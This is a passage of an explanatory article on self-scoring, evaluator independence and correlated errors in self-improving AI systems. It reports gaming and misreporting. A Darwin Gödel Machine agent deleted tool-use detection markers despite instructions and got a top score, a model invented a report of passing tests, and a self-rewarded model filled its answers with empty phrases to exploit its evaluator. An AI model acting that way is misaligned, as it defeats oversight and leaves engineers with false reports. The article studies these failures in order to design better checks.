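An implicit reward depends more on the exact words. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making "restart" more likely takes probability away from words that fit equally well, such as "reboot". Training the help-desk assistant to prefer one reply could therefore lower the score of another reply that gives the same advice. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one-word replies, an implicit reward's accuracy on replies not in the training data stays at 50%, no better than guessing.

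Razin and colleagues reject another explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In their test with Hamiltonian cycles, a model learned to recognise correct routes without learning to produce any. A designer can also ask the model whether a reply is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The researchers found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for this kind of score.

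### Self-Guide

The systems above replace outside rewards with self-scores. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Guide, a method that adds a self-score to an outside reward instead. It addresses a problem with training agents on long tasks, where the environment often gives a reward only at the end, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, so training has little information about which steps helped.

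Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. It then reads the assessment when choosing what to do. Training can also turn the labels into rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, which gives a total for the episode of

R = R_env + λ(r₁ + … + r_T).

Here R_env is the environment's reward, which keeps its full weight throughout training, and r₁ to r_T are the rewards for the T labels. Over 100 training steps, the weight λ is zero for the first 40, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns to zero by step 80.

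Wang and colleagues trained three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), all simulated in text. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Environment reward only | With assessments | With assessments also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| | ScienceWorld | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
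| | WebShop | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| | ScienceWorld | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| | WebShop | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| | WebShop | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The full method improved success in all nine comparisons, by an average of 12.3 points. About two-thirds of that gain, 8.2 points, came from having the agent write assessments and read them before acting. Using the assessments as rewards added the other 4.1 points.

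The timing of the reward mattered. On WebShop with the smallest model, the success rate was 39.7% when assessments were rewarded at full weight from the start, and 49.2% when they were not rewarded at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early assessments were too unreliable to train on. The success rate was 53.2% when the reward stayed at full weight until the end, and 56.3% when it was withdrawn.

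Self-Guide withdraws its self-assigned reward because it could change which policy scores best. A bonus can't do this if it equals the change in a fixed measure of progress, since an agent that moves forward and then back gains nothing overall. Self-Guide's bonuses don't cancel in this way. A WebShop episode can last 15 steps, so at full weight an agent that labels every step positive and then fails collects 1.5, while an agent that succeeds after three positive steps collects 1.3. Self-Guide therefore reduces the reward's weight, λ, to zero, so that only real success counts in the last part of training.

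Wang and colleagues also trained the smallest model to imitate the assessments of the much larger Qwen3-32B, then used the result in the same procedure. Training became unstable when these assessments served as rewards. The researchers suggest that assessments learned from a fixed set of examples didn't suit the agent's changing behaviour. Self-scoring has an advantage here because the agent can learn to assess its progress from the situations it actually meets.

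### ELITE

Coding agents that edit themselves usually test each modified copy on programming tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that skips those tests. ELITE rewrites the program around a language model but doesn't change the model itself. Each of its ten generations runs as follows.

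1. The model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular weakness.
2. It builds each improvement into a separate copy of the same parent agent.
3. Fixed scripts discard copies that don't compile, can't load their tools or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model inspects the remaining edits, decides which are compatible and writes those into one new agent.
5. Stricter scripts run the new agent through a few simple scenarios. If it fails, the parent remains.

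In one generation, one copy could report failed commands but timed out on long outputs, while another could read long outputs but didn't report failures. The combined agent could report failures and read long outputs.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that favours agents whose descendants do well. All three used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs for every system except the starting agent.

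| Agent | Candidate task tests | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| ELITE | 0 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE without fixed checks | 0 | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE scored almost as well as both rivals on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, and cost about $8 to run, compared with $45 and $30. The score comparison probably favours the rivals, because they used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated their scores. ELITE did best on the other two benchmarks, which no system used during its search.

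Tests helped more than the model's own judgment in some comparisons. With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the language model, ELITE reached 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while its rivals reached 50.0% and 48.3%. Ren and colleagues also tried keeping one of the seven copies instead of combining them. When the model picked the copy by its own judgment, the final agent solved 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. When the copy was picked by its results on 30 of those tasks, the final agent solved 91.7%, though it scored slightly lower on Polyglot. They ran each of these variants only once.

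Without the fixed checks, ELITE's final agents were worse than the agent it started from. These scripted checks don't measure how well an agent solves problems, but they can stop a broken one from becoming the parent of the next generation. This matters because edits that look sensible can fail badly. In a generation that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, six of the seven copies solved at least 76.7% of the tasks, and the seventh solved 3.3%.

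All the evidence that ELITE improves its agents comes from external benchmarks. ELITE's own records would show only that each accepted agent had passed the scripts. In the run that the researchers followed most closely, all five accepted updates had passed the scripts, but two of them lowered the benchmark score.

### Conditions for useful self-scores

No experiment has varied everything that might make self-scores succeed, but the successful systems have some features in common. First, the model has to be good at checking the kind of work it is scoring. In Self-Guide, an untrained Qwen3-4B solved 20.3% of ALFWorld tasks without assessments and 58.6% with them. On WebShop, where progress is harder to judge, the assessments raised its success rate only from 11.3% to 17.6%. The help desk could measure this skill by labelling a few hundred replies and comparing how often the assistant accepts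 right and wrong ones. Song and colleagues point out that a small labelled set can make even a checker that tends to rank answers backwards useful, because the designer can learn from the labels that its scores need reversing.

Limiting how much a model is optimised against its own score also helps. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which a model repeatedly compared pairs of its own answers. Each further round generally brought a smaller gain, as more of the surviving answers were ones the model misjudged. Self-Guide used its self-score at full weight for only 20 of 100 training steps, whereas the collapses under agreement rewards came after hundreds of steps in which agreement was the only reward.

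Designers can also keep part of the scoring fixed. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give health advice without human reference answers. A frozen copy of the original model combined several of the current model's answers into one and listed yes-or-no criteria that a good answer should meet. A separate judge model then rewarded each answer for the share of criteria it met. The trained models' answers were at least as good as the combined ones and took about a ninth of the compute per question. The models kept improving until their sampled answers became too similar for combining them to add much.

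Finally, these systems were all trained or tested partly against outcomes they didn't control. Self-Guide kept the environment's reward throughout, ELITE ran its agents through fixed scripts, and Jayalath and colleagues tested their models against criteria written by physicians. Researchers often call such systems self-improving anyway. In their survey, Yang and colleagues require only that the process run without continuous human supervision, and they allow outside verifiers and reward models. A report that a model improved itself may therefore describe a system in which something else did much of the scoring.

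## How do independent evaluators check self-scores?

An independent evaluator can expose an error that more self-scoring would only repeat. For example, if the help desk phones its customers, it will learn that the confident variant solves only 58% of their problems, despite its self-score of 0.74.

Designers can choose among several kinds of check, but each shares something with the model and can miss mistakes that come from what they share.

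| Check | What it may share with the model |
|---|---|
| Executable tests | Files and logs that the model can edit |
| Human labels | Tastes that the model learned from similar people's ratings |
| A model from another developer | Public training text and training methods |
| An ensemble of models | Any mistake that most of its members make |
| Held-out data | The source of the data, including its gaps |

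Executable tests run a program and compare its output with the required output, so persuasive writing can't change the result. But the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Human labels can be less independent than they seem, because a model trained on customers' ratings may share the customers' preference for confident replies.

Held-out data show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases used to select it. Each case still needs a test or a label, so held-out data don't replace the other checks. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had a coding agent improve a program that packs circles into a square. The agent could see its scores for 37 odd numbers of circles. A separate scorer, outside the agent's workspace, later tested the program on 38 even numbers.

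As a harder test, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents on a benchmark that had not been used in their search. An agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for an agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. The improvements were therefore real, but some carried over only in part.

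### How much error a second judge inherits

Independence is a matter of degree, and a correlation can measure it. In the earlier example of 100 equally good variants, the winner's score was 12.5 points too high on average. A second judge with unrelated errors would score the winner at 60% on average, which is its true reward. Suppose instead that the two judges' errors are correlated. If the errors are normally distributed, the second judge's expected error on a variant is

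E[e₂ | e₁] = ρ (σ₂/σ₁) e₁,

where e₁ is the first judge's error on that variant, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two judges' errors, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the errors have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, the second judge inherits 60% of the winner's overestimation. It scores the winner at 67.5% on average, so the engineers see confirmation of a gain that doesn't exist.

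Adding more judges of the same kind does not reduce the overestimation. If each one's errors correlate at 0.6 with the first judge's, each overrates the winner by 7.5 points on average, and so does their average, because averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share. A more accurate judge overrates the winner less. If the second judge's errors have the same correlation but half the spread, it overrates the winner by 30% as much as the first judge does.

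Many checks produce a yes or a no instead of a score. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the corresponding formula. If one checker accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts a share p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the effect of the correlation. Some invented examples:

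| First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 13.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this table, halving the second checker's error rate helps more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims from five datasets, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations.

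Choosing a checker from another model family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. With one type of classifier, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who built the models. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's writing.

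### Finding shared errors without labels

Engineers can use logic to find some errors that checkers share, even when nobody has the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each checker two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both claims, they share an error, and an engineer can count such cases without knowing which claim is true.

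Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so their contradictory answers reveal at least six shared errors. In the other four, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That checker's answers are consistent, so they alone don't show that it is wrong.

In the experiments, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. It gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, and that minimum is least useful for the most consistent checkers, because a checker trained never to contradict itself can share many errors with another while the method detects almost none of them.

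### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Two models can look alike simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Researchers therefore measure how far the match exceeds what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed match − expected match)/(1 − expected match).

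If the results matched on 91% of questions, the similarity would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to exam questions were right. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. The usual precaution against self-preference is to bar a model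 from judging its own answers, but this would still leave a bias towards models that resemble it.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is worrying for anyone who plans to check strong models with other strong models. But the result is a correlation, and the models are now several generations old. To test the cause, the researchers would have had to make a model less similar to others without changing its ability, which they note they could not do.

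The later paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also links higher accuracy to more similar mistakes, using data on hundreds of models. It describes two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The companies have announced no connection, so a designer who picked the second model as an outside check would have had no warning of this overlap.

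### Nine judges with two votes

Evaluators often use a panel of judges to make up for the weaknesses of a single one. If nine judges made unrelated mistakes and each was right about two-thirds of the time, a majority vote would be right far more often than any of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer for each pair.

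The errors of two judges correlated at 0.391 on average. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

A panel of independent judges, each as accurate as its counterpart on the actual panel, would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

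When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above their usual rate but far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the 100 people often disagreed with each other.

The same pattern appears where the answers are less open to interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote sometimes missed a right answer that a model had given. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) describes a small exploratory test on 46 hard science questions. Four models from two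 developers all got the same six wrong, and the wrong answers that the developers' models shared tended to be confident.

In these tests, the best single judge did at least as well as the panel, but the researchers could identify that judge only because they had the right answers. A company without any labelled cases would not know which judge to trust.

### Ensemble rewards

Ensembles can help even when their members share errors, and one method for training on self-scores benefits from an ensemble of only two models. Tan and colleagues concluded that the worst errors are those that follow the model's own wrong votes, and they designed the method to weaken that link.

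1. Two policies each answer a question eight times.
2. The program averages the two policies' answer shares and finds the leading answer.
3. It estimates a confidence α in the leading answer, from the answer shares and the probabilities that the policies gave to their own words.
4. Each sampled answer earns (1 − α) times its average share, plus α if it is the leading answer.
5. The program trains on fewer copies of the leading answer when its confidence is low.
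6. Each policy learns from its own part of the question set, which keeps the two from becoming identical. After training, the program merges them into one model.

In the earlier example, six of the assistant's ten replies gave the wrong setting, A, three gave the right setting, B, and one gave C. If a second policy answers A twice, B seven times and C once, the average shares are 40%, 50% and 10%, so the right answer now leads. With α at 0.5, each answer's reward is half its average share, plus 0.5 for the leader. B therefore gets 0.75, A gets 0.20 and C gets 0.05. If the second policy had instead given the same answers as the first, A would have led with 60% and received 0.80, while B would have received 0.15.

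Tan and colleagues tested the method with the same model and mathematics problems they had used for the majority reward. Its average accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best self-rewarding method and 38.9% for training on correct answers. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the ensemble did the most harm.

The two policies still made many mistakes together. On questions where their combined vote was wrong, the rewards used in training were off by an average of 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on every sample would have raised that error to 0.655, so the method removed less than a quarter of it.

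### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a different reward. They gave an evaluator the model's solution to a problem and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model itself, with its latest weights. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers trained it on correct answers.

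They then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to fill its solutions with empty phrases claiming that no other answer was logically possible, or to repeat the final answer many times. The researchers suggest that these phrases exploit the evaluator's bias toward positive judgments.

Accuracy still collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts added evaluators. They computed the reward by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of "Yes" from the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. One very low probability lowers this average sharply. If three evaluators put the probability at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the reward is −1.23, which is worse than the −0.69 from four evaluators at 0.5. The model nevertheless found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly.

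Tan and colleagues' ensemble showed no such collapse, even with about a million training samples, possibly because their program counts only final answers, so a persuasive explanation does not raise the score. The experiments also differ in models, data and training length, and nobody has compared the two ensembles directly.

A small number of true answers did help. For some of the problems, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt before asking whether the model's answer was right. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

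According to the researchers, the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness, so empty phrases no longer reliably earn high scores. However, the problems were all of one kind, and known answers to arithmetic problems might do little to restrain a model that also writes legal advice, where different phrases might score well.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator that never changes, but an evaluator that changes freely may drift along with the model. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluators under strict rules. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

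One of the system's tasks is writing scientific papers, for which no automatic test exists. The system therefore needs a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known correct answers or human labels, to test its reviewers. The anchor is 100 real papers, of which human reviewers had accepted half and rejected half.

1. The program starts with one workspace, which contains a paper writer, a paper reviewer and a *meta-agent*, a model that edits the code of all three.
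2. It freezes the current reviewer for a period called an *epoch*. Throughout the epoch, this reviewer grades every writer.
3. The meta-agent produces edited copies of promising workspaces. The program scores the new writers with the frozen reviewer, and the new reviewers, called challengers, on the anchor.
4. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the frozen reviewer only if it has a higher anchor score. A tie leaves the old reviewer in place.
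5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers and any scores that came from elsewhere.
6. The next epoch begins with the new reviewer frozen. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before.

The anchor score in step 4 is cautious. The program uses the number of papers a reviewer has judged correctly and incorrectly to estimate a level that the reviewer's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. A challenger that has judged 9 of 10 papers correctly gets 0.64, while a current reviewer that has judged 80 of 100 correctly gets 0.73. The current reviewer keeps its place despite its lower raw accuracy, because the challenger's result could easily be luck.

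Erasing old scores prevents the program from comparing scores given under different standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 80% of an old writer's papers, and a stricter successor accepts 40% of a better writer's. If the program kept both figures, it would keep developing the old writer. To save computing, it regrades old papers only when the search returns to the writer that produced them.

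The labelled papers are also split into three separate groups of 100. The meta-agent has access to results on the first group while it edits. The program uses the second group, the anchor, to select among workspaces and reviewers. The researchers use the third group only to measure the final agents.

### A reviewer that favoured machine-written papers

An evaluator can do well on its anchor and still misjudge what the search produces. Iacob and colleagues ran a baseline search with fixed evaluators, and its best reviewer agreed with the human decisions on 88% of the final test papers. It accepted 45% of those human-written papers, but 64% to 86% of the papers from three machine writers, depending on the writer.

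To correct this, the system collected the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. In the next epoch, it rewarded challengers for rejecting those papers as well as for agreeing with the human decisions on the anchor. The search then selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the papers from the system's two best writers.

This correction lowered the accuracy of the system's reviewer, measured as agreement with human decisions on the test papers, from 84% to 80%. The baseline's reviewer scored 88%. The test had 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so an accuracy of 80% and an acceptance rate of 32% imply that the new reviewer rejected about 19 papers that people had accepted and accepted about one that they had rejected.

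The evidence does not establish that the original leniency was self-preference, as Iacob and colleagues describe it. No person reviewed the machine-written papers, so the baseline's reviewer may have been right to accept more of them. The corrected reviewer earned credit for rejecting machine-written papers regardless of quality, so its equal acceptance rates may not reflect equal quality. It also accepted only 10% of the papers from the baseline's writer, so the rates are equal only for writers that developed in the same search.

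The system's results in programming raise a similar doubt. Its best coding agent solved 23 of the final test's 28 tasks (82.1%), only two more than the baseline's best agent (75.0%). Tests scored the coding agents during the search, and an evolving code reviewer supplied an additional score. Every reviewer before the last one approved more than 80% of the code changes that failed their tests. The best coding agent appeared during the period of those lenient reviewers, so their ability to tell good code from bad is unlikely to explain its success. A better explanation may be that most of the useful edits changed code that the coding agent and the reviewer shared.

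The final reviewer was stricter with all code, including code that worked. It approved 21% of the failing changes and only 35% of the passing ones.

### An agent that removed the markers

Even a check that runs as ordinary code can fail if the agent can alter what the code examines. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. The fault was that, given a long input, the underlying language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its result without running anything. In one case it invented a full report of passing tests.

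To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitation and, if it did, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2.0.

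One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then had nothing to find, and the model could go on inventing results. An engineer who kept the agent with the highest score would have kept the one that disabled the check and discarded a partial solution.

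The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, because agents cheated this way more often when they could read it. Hiding the code was not enough, because the agent could still edit the markers the detector relied on. It would be safer to record tool use outside the agent's workspace, as Liang and colleagues did with their final scorer. Reading the changes to the agent's code also exposed the cheating, but that requires someone who can understand every change.

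### When the check becomes the target

When a search consults an evaluator repeatedly, it starts to optimise for that evaluator's scores. Iacob and colleagues show this in a version of their system that never replaced its reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the selection set, a far higher rate than people accept human papers. When the system did replace its reviewer, the last one still accepted about 90%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different reviewers.

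The anchor can develop the same problem, but more slowly. Suppose 20 challengers would each judge 80% of papers correctly in the long run, and the program tests them all on the same 100 labelled papers. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87.5% on average, because picking the highest score favors challengers that got lucky on those papers. The program may then replace a reviewer with a challenger that is no better, and confirm the choice on the same papers at the next checkpoint.

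Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimated anchor score is within η of the reviewer's exact score on the full anchor, a single replacement lowers the exact score by at most 2η. If η is 3 points, the score could drop by up to 6 points. The guarantee covers only the papers in the anchor. A final test set measures performance on other papers, but it too loses its independence if designers look at the result, revise the system and test it again on the same cases.

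Fresh labels would solve much of this problem where people can supply them. At the help desk, each week's customers provide new cases that no earlier variant could have exploited. Fitted Q Evaluation gets no new cases because it refits its estimator to the same recordings. For other tasks, the answer arrives too late or takes too much expertise to obtain. For example, a customer might ask whether a software change will cause trouble in three years.

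An anchor also tests an evaluator only on the kinds of cases it contains. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the anchor contained human-written papers, but the reviewers then graded machine-written ones. A designer could ask experts to label some of the machine-written papers and add those to the anchor, as long as the experts could still tell which ones were good.
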